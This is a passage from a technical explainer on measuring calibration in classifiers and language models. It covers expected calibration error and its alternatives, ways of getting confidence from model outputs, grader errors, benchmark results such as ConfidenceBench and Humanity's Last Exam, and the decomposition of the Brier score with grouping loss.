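In the example with two questions, moving both scores back to 0.5 changes them by an average of 0.001, so the distance is 0.001, while ECE is 0.499. The distance is never larger than ECE, because replacing each score with the true accuracy at that score always produces perfect calibration, and the average change this requires equals the ECE.

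The distance to the nearest calibrated system depends on the questions as well as the scores. That system might give different scores to two questions that currently share one, and a list of scores and outcomes does not show which questions could be separated this way. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any measure based on such a list can determine the distance only to within a quadratic gap. Ignoring constants, a measured value of 0.01 might mean a distance of 0.01 or 0.1.

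They identify three measures that achieve this or come close. One is **smooth calibration error**, which uses the formula with w(s) above but allows only rules w that change by no more than the score does. In the two-question example, w can differ by at most 0.002 between the two scores, so the result is about 0.0005.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend that people who want to keep using bins shift all the boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the measured error. The result is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With bins 0.1 wide, a random boundary falls between 0.499 and 0.501 only 2% of the time, so the average binned error is 0.01 instead of 0 or 0.499. But adding the bin width brings the total to 0.11, for a system whose distance from calibration is 0.001. Narrower bins add less to the total, but a boundary separates the two scores more often.

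Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE replaces bins with a moving average, so there are no bin boundaries to choose. According to Berta and colleagues, it sets the width of the average automatically and produces a reliability diagram along with a number that is consistent with the distance from calibration. That number measures smoothed gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it neither estimates nor bounds ECE. Smoothing also removes real changes in accuracy that are narrower than the averaging window.

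### Comparing neighbouring answers

Chatterjee and Barber keep squared ECE as the target but do without bins. Their rankECE sorts the n answers by score and multiplies the error of each answer by the error of the next:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y(i) − s(i)) · (y(i+1) − s(i+1)), for i from 1 to n − 1.

The products work because neighbouring answers have nearly the same score but independent outcomes. The table shows pairs of answers that both have a score of 0.8, so a right answer has an error of +0.2 and a wrong one has an error of −0.8.

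| Pair | Product | Share of pairs if accuracy is 80% | Share of pairs if accuracy is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.04 | 64% | 49% |
| One right, one wrong | −0.16 | 32% | 42% |
| Both wrong | 0.64 | 4% | 9% |
| Average product | | 0 | 0.01 |

The product of the errors on two independent answers averages zero under perfect calibration and 0.1² when confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1. The noise in the two answers averages out of the product, whereas squaring a single answer's error would add that answer's noise to the average.

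Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE lies between zero and the true squared ECE, and that with at least four answers it is zero only if the system is perfectly calibrated. They also prove two tighter lower bounds. The expected value is below the true squared ECE by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the calibration gap moves up and down along the confidence scale. It is also at least as large as the population squared error with K bins, minus 4K/n.

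One of their examples shows the advantage of rankECE over bins. The calibration gap alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 for 100 cycles along the confidence scale, so the true squared ECE is 0.04. With ten bins, the positive and negative gaps nearly cancel within each bin, and the binned value is at most 0.004. With 10,000 answers, the expected rankECE is between 0.032 and 0.04. But if each cycle is much shorter than the spacing between answers, neighbouring answers often have gaps of opposite sign, and rankECE is close to zero as well. The impossibility result means that every method must fail to detect some patterns of miscalibration.

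They also tested rankECE on four language models that classify text as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 product reviews. It came substantially closer than binned estimates to a reference value from 50,000 reviews. One binned estimate used a bin for every 20 reviews and stayed too high at every sample size. With K bins and n reviews, noise adds about K/(6n) to the squared error of a perfectly calibrated system with evenly spread scores, which is always about 0.008 when K is n/20.

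The main weakness of rankECE is that its estimates can vary a lot from one test to another. Chatterjee and Barber's general bound puts an estimate within about 0.10 of its expected value in 95% of tests with 1,000 answers, and within 0.03 with 10,000. A uniform gap of 0.1 produces a squared ECE of only 0.01, which is smaller than either limit, so the bound is not much use, although estimates typically vary less than it allows. An estimate can also be negative, and it measures squared gaps, so readers cannot compare it directly with published ECE values. When many answers share a score, their order is arbitrary, so the method averages over all possible orders.

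### Testing for perfect calibration

Sometimes the question is only whether a measured error could be due to chance. Chatterjee and Barber turn rankECE into a test. For large samples, they reject perfect calibration at the 5% level if

√n · rankECE / √(average of s²(1 − s)²) > 1.645.

With 1,000 answers whose scores are all close to 0.8, the cut-off for rankECE is about 0.008, and a uniform gap between confidence and accuracy would have to be about 0.09 to reach it. If the evaluator instead compared overall accuracy with average confidence, a uniform gap of 0.025 would be significant in the same data. But that comparison misses gaps that cancel out across answers, which the rank test can detect. The better test depends on the kind of miscalibration the evaluator expects.

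Roelofs and colleagues estimated how much data such tests need when they use root-mean-square ECE. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and simulated systems with different true errors. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, the error had to exceed 10% before the tests found it reliably. If a small test finds no significant miscalibration, this says very little about whether the system is well calibrated. (These tests are for a single, fixed sample. Checking a live system again and again raises the chance of a false alarm.)

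### What to report with an ECE

Anyone who publishes an ECE should also report how many answers and bins they used, whether the bins had equal widths or equal counts, how many answers each bin held, and whether the gaps were squared. If the conclusion changes between 10 and 20 bins, readers need to know that too.

An interval shows how much the estimate would vary from one test to another. Kumar and colleagues calculated theirs by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new test sets from the original answers, with replacement, and measuring the error in each. This captures variation but not bias. Resampling also adds noise to that already in the original answers, which tends to raise ECE. The 100 answers in the earlier worked example had an ECE of 0.110, but resampling them would give an average of about 0.12.

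The most informative addition to a reported ECE is a baseline simulated under perfect calibration. The evaluator keeps the system's scores but simulates new outcomes, marking each answer correct with a probability equal to its score, and then computes ECE with the same bins. Repeating both steps at least 1,000 times shows the ECE values that a perfectly calibrated system with these scores would produce.

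For the same 100 answers, a perfectly calibrated system would have an expected ECE of about 0.05, treating every score as equal to its bin's average. Roughly 95% of simulated values for such a system are below 0.09, so the measured 0.110 is probably not just noise. Subtracting the 0.05 baseline and reporting 0.06 would be wrong, because noise adds less to the ECE when the gaps between confidence and accuracy are real. A fair report would give the ECE as 0.11 from 100 answers in three occupied bins, alongside the baseline. Publishing the individual scores and outcomes lets other people repeat the calculation with different bins or another estimator.

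## Confidence and correctness in language models

An image classifier gives a probability for each class, and its test images are already labelled. A language model's free-text answer is only words, so to compute ECE, the evaluator has to choose how to get a confidence score from the model and how to mark the answer right or wrong. Either choice can change the result as much as switching models.

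In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on about 4,300 short factual questions. The model's expected calibration error was 0.52 when they used the confidence it stated, and 0.18 when they used how consistently it gave the same answer.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives its sequence likelihood, the probability that the model would write exactly that text.

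Using token probabilities as a measure of confidence works well for multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probability of the token "B" is the model's probability for option B, and the evaluator can treat it like a classifier's output.

In free text, sequence likelihood depends on the wording as well as the answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 45% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 15% of the time. It gives the same answer in 95% of cases, but no wording has a likelihood above 0.45. Longer answers also tend to have lower likelihoods. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole text has a likelihood of 0.37. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length, but the average is not the probability of any event, so there is no reason to expect it to match accuracy.

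Token probabilities are also harder to use as a measure of confidence when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is B, the next token is almost certain to be "B", whether or not the reasoning was sound. Many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal token probabilities.

### The probability that an answer is true

Another approach is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this score, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It avoids the problem of wording because all the uncertainty is in a single token. But it still needs access to token probabilities, and a false belief that produced a wrong answer can also make the model judge that answer true.

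The same paper introduced P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", which estimates whether the model can answer a question before it gives an answer. A small classifier computes this estimate from the model's internal activations, after training on questions the model got right or wrong.

A confidence score can have a very low ECE even if it doesn't depend on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. One of their scores was the model's chance of getting the question right, so all ten answers to a question received the same score. This score had an ECE of 0.01, but for a question the model gets right half the time, it is 0.5 for right and wrong answers alike.

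They then tested ten real methods, including P(True), P(IK) and stated confidence, on 11 language models. Most methods gave similar scores to answers with the same meaning, as they should, but were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence is a score that the model writes in its output, such as "Confidence: 85%". Most public comparisons use it because it works with any model and takes almost no extra computation.

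The confidence a model states in its response is generated text, and nothing forces it to agree with the model's token probabilities. Models tend to use only a few high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models on a set of training problems. Stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it was concentrated at high values for wrong answers too.

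### Agreement among sampled answers

An evaluator can also estimate confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives the same answer. This method requires neither token probabilities nor the model's own statements of confidence, but it is hard to decide which answers count as the same.

To compute Sem-ECE, Wang, Xiao and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and had a second language model, GPT-5.4, group them by meaning. They took the largest group's meaning as the answer and its share of the samples as the confidence score. If 40 of 50 samples mean "Paris", the score is 0.8.

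Using the same samples to choose the answer and to score it makes the score slightly too high. If a model is evenly split between two answers, one will usually be ahead by chance in 50 samples, and the leading answer's share will average about 0.56 instead of 0.50. The second version of Sem-ECE removes this bias by choosing the answer from 25 samples and measuring its share in the other 25. The score can instead be too low when the answer chosen from the first 25 samples is not the model's most common one. The two versions differ mainly on questions where the top two answers are close.

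The table compares this second version with stated confidence on two tests. SimpleQA has short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very difficult academic ones.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | HLE accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 10.1% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
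| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 15.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 6.9% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Agreement had the lower ECE in nine of these ten comparisons, and in 12 of 15 with a third test included. The ranking of models also depends on which score is used. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 has by far the lowest ECE for stated confidence, but for agreement its ECE is about the same as Grok's and much higher than GPT-5.4's and Gemini's.

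Agreement is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. If all 50 samples give the same wrong answer, the score is 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of about 0.84 on SimpleQA but was right only 48% of the time. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each question requires 50 answers and a second model to group them. Grouping errors change the score, raising it when the second model merges two different answers and lowering it when the model splits one answer in two.

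The held-out version's ECE was never higher than the simpler version's in any of the 15 comparisons. This is weaker evidence for the held-out version than it seems, because all five models were overconfident by this measure, so anything that lowers the scores a little will lower ECE. The researchers also identified questions for which the held-out version has the lower ECE but is further from the value that unlimited samples would give.

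### How grading changes the label

ECE treats the grader's verdict as the truth. Suppose a grader marks a share a of right answers as wrong, and a share b of wrong answers as right. If the system is perfectly calibrated, its measured accuracy at a score of p is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones (a = 0.1, b = 0). If answers with a score of 0.9 are actually right 90% of the time, their measured accuracy is 81%, and the system looks overconfident by 9 points because of the grader's errors. A grader that accepts wrong answers can hide real overconfidence. If answers scored at 0.9 are actually right 80% of the time, and the grader accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, measured accuracy is 90% and the 10-point gap disappears.

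*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a collection of financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. An automatic grader checked whether each answer contained the expected text or number. In the harder version of the test, which mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more.

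Sánchez then audited the grader and found that it had marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format or "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional regrading reduced the number of wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 72% to about 50%. Sánchez checked 34 of the answers that the regrading had changed from wrong to right, without seeing which model had written each one, and rejected four of the changes.

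The expected answer to one question included something the question didn't ask for. Three of the six models never included it in their answers, so they scored zero. The answer key therefore caused a difference in scores between models on that question.

When a model uses a narrow range of confidence scores, a few verdicts on whether its answers are correct can change its ECE a great deal. In the easier version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right, so its ECE was about 0.16. If ten of the 21 answers marked wrong were really correct, its ECE would be about 0.07. Both figures are imprecise because the answers cover only 41 different questions.

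Evaluators also must decide how to score a model that refuses to answer or leaves out its confidence. Wang, Xiao and colleagues counted a missing confidence as 100%. ConfidenceBench, a multiple-choice test discussed below, replaces an unusable response with a random choice among four options and a confidence of 25%, which is perfectly calibrated on average. The same failure to follow instructions therefore raises measured overconfidence under the first method but does not, on average, worsen measured calibration under the second.

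Whether a model is calibrated on long answers depends on whether the grader marks each claim or the whole text. Suppose a biography makes 20 factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. If the model states a confidence of 95%, it is perfectly calibrated when each claim is marked separately, but overconfident by 59 points when a single error fails the whole text. Marking claims separately gives more informative labels, but then each claim needs its own confidence score, and the evaluator must decide how to divide the text into claims. Readers cannot interpret an ECE for long answers unless they know which unit the scores and labels refer to.

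Changing the wording of a prompt can change the answer, the stated confidence or both. Xia and colleagues separated these effects by comparing confidence scores only across prompts that led to the same answer, and found most methods fairly robust. Their measure of robustness is 1 minus the typical variation in the score, so a method rated 0.95 still has scores that vary by about 5 percentage points between prompts. That variation is as large as many published differences in ECE, so reports of stated confidence should include the exact prompt.

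### The effect of post-training

Early results suggested that large language models were well calibrated before they were trained as assistants. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. ECE rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE for the chosen answer alone.

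The training objectives plausibly explain why post-training can make models overconfident. Like the Brier score, the loss that models minimize when learning to predict text is lowest on average when the predicted probability is the true one. If option B is correct in 70% of questions that look alike to the model, the best prediction is a probability of 70% for B. Post-training often rewards good answers instead. If each of the other three options is correct 10% of the time, a model that chooses answers with matching probabilities is right 52% of the time, while a model that always answers B is right 70% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of B towards 100%, so both token probabilities and agreement among samples overstate the chance that B is correct.

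Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature adjustment, which had also worked for image classifiers, largely restored calibration in a model trained on human preferences. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in 2023 that such models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. The GPT-4 result covers only token probabilities on one multiple-choice test, so it doesn't show that post-training harms calibration in general. The effect depends on which confidence score is used and on what the training rewards.

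Newer work rewards calibration directly. One method, RLCR, gives the model a reward of

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the answer's Brier score, so the model earns most on average by stating its true chance of being right.

Wang, Luo and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B this way. Its ECE fell, but its confidence scores became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

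They trace this to the habit of stating high confidence. The model learns only from the values it tries, and the adjustment for each value is

(how often the model states it) × (its expected reward − the average reward).

If the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts, it rarely tries 30%, which would earn a higher reward on a hard question. The adjustment away from 95% is also small, because the average reward is almost entirely the reward for stating 95%. The model can still lower its ECE by replacing 95% with another single value for all its answers, one closer to its average accuracy.

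Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples with a wider range of confidence values, before any rewards. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for a response halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the response's own correctness. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones, and the average is still 0.6. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value. Across 16 tests of mathematics and general reasoning, models that started from CalibSFT had lower calibration error and better separation of right and wrong answers with all five reward methods, at similar accuracy. (Whether confidence learned in one subject holds in another is a further question.)

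### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares larger models on 200 original multiple-choice questions, kept private so that they could not end up in training data. There are 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation and the exact words of well-known texts. The other 50 are about facts meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100.

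The main measure was the Brier score. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. It scored 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

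The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but accuracy affects it too. A model that is right 82% of the time and always reports 100% confidence is overconfident by 18 points, yet its score of 0.18 is slightly better than that of the random guesser, which is perfectly calibrated. A model's rank on this test therefore reflects both its accuracy and how well its confidence predicts which answers are right.

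The paper also concludes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 is described as the best calibrated, but their Brier scores are the same to three decimal places. Several models scored worse than the random guesser despite reasonable accuracy, which is stronger evidence that an accurate model's confidence can be unreliable. The comparison with people is also weak because it relies on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question and scored 0.105.

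Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench but overconfident on HLE in the Sem-ECE study. On HLE, its accuracy was 20.5% and its ECE was 0.46. Underconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the model's accuracy, so at least 0.25 of the ECE came from overconfidence. Neither test shows that the model is underconfident or overconfident in general.

### Humanity's Last Exam

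Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is probably the most prominent test with published figures for both accuracy and calibration. It has 2,500 questions, mostly with short exact answers, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. The model being tested gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answer. The calibration figure is the root-mean-square version of expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points.

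The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published the first four results in the table below in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The other four come from a May 2026 table in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, which credits Scale AI. The last column is the sum of accuracy and error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
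|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |

Calibration error has fallen as accuracy has risen, but this would happen even if the models' confidence had not changed. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, its calibration error in percentage points is 90 minus its accuracy. The error is 85 at 5% accuracy, 45 at 45%, and zero at 90%, although the model's confidence never helps identify which answers are wrong.

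Adding a model's accuracy to its root-mean-square calibration error helps separate the effect of higher accuracy from the effect of changes in confidence. The error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence cannot exceed this sum. If a model is overconfident and gives every answer the same confidence, the sum equals that confidence. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 25 points and error fell by 21. If both models had given every answer the same confidence, error would have fallen by 25 points, so these figures are no evidence that the newer model is better at recognizing its mistakes. GPT-5's average confidence was at most 75%, so if earlier models averaged about 90%, higher accuracy alone cannot explain its lower error.

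Comparing models with the same accuracy removes this problem. On the December 2026 leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the model just above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, compared with Gemini's 51. The two models do differ in stated confidence, since the first model's average must be between about 26% and 67%. But the lower error doesn't show that the first model is less confident in its wrong answers, because stating 66% for every answer would also give an error of about 20.

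A low calibration error can come from modest confidence as well as from high accuracy. The most accurate model on the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39. In August 2025, the leaderboard already included a model with a lower error, 34, although it answered only 20.3% of the questions correctly and its average confidence was at most 54%.

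The way the organizers chose the questions also makes comparisons between years harder. Before accepting a question, they tested it on several leading models of the time and generally rejected it if those models could answer it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If the organizers keep only the 100 it got wrong, its confidence on the final test is still 90%, but its accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 90 percentage points. This selection partly explains the very high calibration errors of the 2024 models. Later models were not used to filter the questions, so the questions are difficult for them but were not selected because those models got them wrong.

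Some of the answer keys are probably wrong as well. According to Wikipedia, FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. Those subjects make up about 18% of the test, so up to about 5% of all questions could be affected. A model that answered those questions correctly with full confidence would be marked wrong and look badly overconfident on them.

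The organizers have since released revised versions, including HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 80.2% accuracy on this set. A model with that accuracy could state 90% confidence in every answer and have a calibration error of only about 10 percentage points.

Results from different tests are even less comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, a Brier score on 200 multiple-choice questions, most of which the model got right. Its error of 51 on HLE is a root-mean-square error on 2,500 questions, most of which it got wrong.

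## What a calibration error of zero leaves out

If a system is perfectly calibrated and all anyone knows about an answer is its confidence score, no rule for deciding when to answer scores higher on average than the penalty-based threshold L / (1 + L). Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues proved this for yes-or-no decisions in general in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025).

A rule that uses only the score must treat all answers with a score of p the same way. A share p of those answers are right, so the threshold gives the better choice between answering and abstaining at every score, and no other rule based only on the score can do better.

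The guarantee holds only for queries from the population on which the system is calibrated. It doesn't cover rules that use the question as well as the score, or establish whether different scores would have been more useful. A system can follow the best rule for its scores and still do badly because the scores contain little information.

### Three systems with the same answers

Suppose three systems give the same answers to 1,000 questions, 700 of them right, but assign different confidence scores. System A gives every answer a score of 0.70. System B gives 0.95 to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 0.325 to the other 400, of which 130 are right. System C gives 0.99 to B's first group and 0.90 to its second.

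| System | Scores | ECE | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1,000 answered, 300 wrong | none answered | none answered |
| B | 0.95 and 0.325 | 0 | 600 answered, 30 wrong | 600 answered, 30 wrong | 600 answered, 30 wrong |
| C | 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.254 | 1,000 answered, 300 wrong | 1,000 answered, 300 wrong | 600 answered, 30 wrong |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, and each uses the best rule for its scores. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 0.9. A then declines every question and earns nothing, while B answers 600 questions with a 5% error rate and earns 300 points. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the threshold is 0.5, and A earns 400 points while B earns 540.

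C has a very poor ECE of 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.254, but with a threshold of 0.95 it answers exactly the same questions as B. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) prove that moving the threshold is as good as recalibrating the scores whenever accuracy never falls as the score rises. However, finding the right threshold takes the same labelled data as recalibration. Without that data, the operator of C would probably set the threshold at 0.9, and C would answer everything and lose 2,000 points.

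Recalibration turns C into B by replacing 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.90 with 0.325. It can't turn A into B, because it can only replace A's single score, 0.70, with another single score. This is also why recalibration does little for abstention when it leaves the scores in the same order, as Rabanser and Papernot found.

Miscalibration costs points only when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. The cost per question is then

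(1 + L) × | accuracy at that score − threshold |.

With L = 9, C loses 10 × 0.575 = 5.75 points per question in its lower group, or 2,300 points over 400 questions. This accounts for the whole difference between C's −2,000 points and B's 300. The gap of 0.04 in C's upper group doesn't change its score, because 0.99 and 0.95 are both above the threshold.

This makes ECE a poor guide to how much recalibration will help. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. An estimate based on the formula above explained 88% of the variation in how much a standard recalibration method improved decisions. ECE and three other measures of calibration error were very weakly related to the improvement.

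### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate what A lacks from what C lacks in 1973. It splits the Brier score into three parts. Suppose a share w of the answers have a score of p, and a share q of those are right. Let a be the overall accuracy. The average squared error at that score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as for a single answer with a chance q of being right. Averaging over all scores gives

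Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² + Σ w q(1 − q).

According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), a forecaster named Sanders had already reached this two-part version. Murphy's step was to split the second sum. Since the average of q is a, the average of q² is a² plus the variance of q, and therefore

Σ w q(1 − q) = a(1 − a) − Σ w(q − a)².

Substituting this into the previous line gives

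Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the calibration error, which uses squared gaps where ECE uses absolute gaps. The second is the **resolution**, which measures how much accuracy at each score differs from overall accuracy. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The last term is the base uncertainty, which depends only on overall accuracy.

| System | Squared calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
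|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| B | 0 | 0.094 | 0.210 | 0.116 |
| C | 0.133 | 0.094 | 0.210 | 0.249 |

B's resolution is 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.375² = 0.094, which accounts for its whole advantage over A. A system whose scores completely separate right answers from wrong ones would reach the maximum resolution here, 0.210.

C has a worse Brier score than A, although C's scores support much better abstention with the right threshold. To distinguish a system that needs recalibration from one that needs better information, readers therefore need the three separate terms of the Brier score, not just the total.

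Resolution, however, ignores whether accuracy rises or falls with the score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that is always certain and always wrong, which has the highest possible resolution. If B swapped its two scores, its resolution would still be 0.094, but a threshold of 0.9 would make it answer the 400 questions on which it is least accurate. This can't happen to a calibrated system, because its accuracy rises with its scores by definition.

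The split is also only approximate when a bin contains a range of scores. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that the three terms combined differed from the true Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 for confidence that language models stated in words. The difference was at most 0.001 for a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, because its scores varied less within each bin.

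### Low ECE and low resolution in language models

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applies Murphy's split to small models from the Qwen2.5 family. It recalibrates stated confidence, a probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers, then compares the three. The table covers the 842 test questions with all three scores, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

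| Confidence score | ECE, 15 bins | Squared calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Agreement has nearly twice the ECE but a better Brier score, because it also has twice the resolution. Ghosh and colleagues predicted before the experiment that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. On the full test data, the three ECEs were statistically indistinguishable.

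This happened because recalibrated stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy, much like system A's. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of a model and a dataset, and the recalibrated confidence never rose above 0.50 in nine of them. With a threshold of 0.5 or higher, a system using this score would decline nearly every question.

Even the resolution of 0.032 may overstate how informative stated confidence is. The researchers recalibrated each combination separately and then pooled the results, so a score that only reported each combination's average accuracy would still have some resolution. The evidence also comes from one family of models with at most 7 billion parameters.

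### Grouping loss

B's scores may also omit information. Its 600 answers with a score of 0.95 could consist of 300 that are certain to be right and 300 that are right 90% of the time. ECE and resolution would be the same if all 600 were right 95% of the time, since both depend only on the average accuracy at each score.

Grouping loss measures this hidden variation. It is the variance of the true chances of being correct among answers with the same score, averaged over all scores:

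grouping loss = E[ (true chance of being correct − accuracy at that score)² ].

Suppose two groups of answers of equal size share a score of 0.80, but one group is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. Average accuracy is 80%, so ECE is zero. Each group's accuracy is 0.15 from the average, so the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. Scoring the groups separately, at 0.95 and 0.65, would lower the Brier score by that amount, from 0.160 to 0.1375.

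The Brier score then has a second split:

Brier score = squared calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain if every score equalled the true chance of being correct. The irreducible loss and the grouping loss add up to Murphy's base uncertainty minus resolution. Tasche (2021) proves this in *Calibrating sufficiently* and credits Murphy and Winkler with noticing in 1977 that a forecaster could remove all the visible calibration error and still fall short of the true probabilities. Kull and Flach named this shortfall the grouping loss in the 2010s.

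The "true chance" that an answer is correct depends on the information available. A factual answer is either right or wrong, so given the complete question and answer, its chance of being correct is 1 or 0. By that standard, a calibrated system's whole Brier score is grouping loss. Grouping loss is more useful when measured relative to information a system could realistically use, such as the topic of the question or the model's internal activations. Tasche similarly describes it as a gap between the observable information and the information the scores use.

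The harm from grouping loss depends on the threshold. The table uses the earlier example of two groups that share a score of 0.80 and assumes 1,000 questions.

| A wrong answer loses | Threshold | Points, shared score | Points, separate scores | Points lost by sharing | Bounds on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 to 35 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 50 to 216 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 0 to 401 |

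At a threshold of 0.5, the system should answer both groups, so separate scores would not change its decisions. At 0.75 it wrongly answers the weaker group, and at 0.9 it wrongly declines the stronger one.

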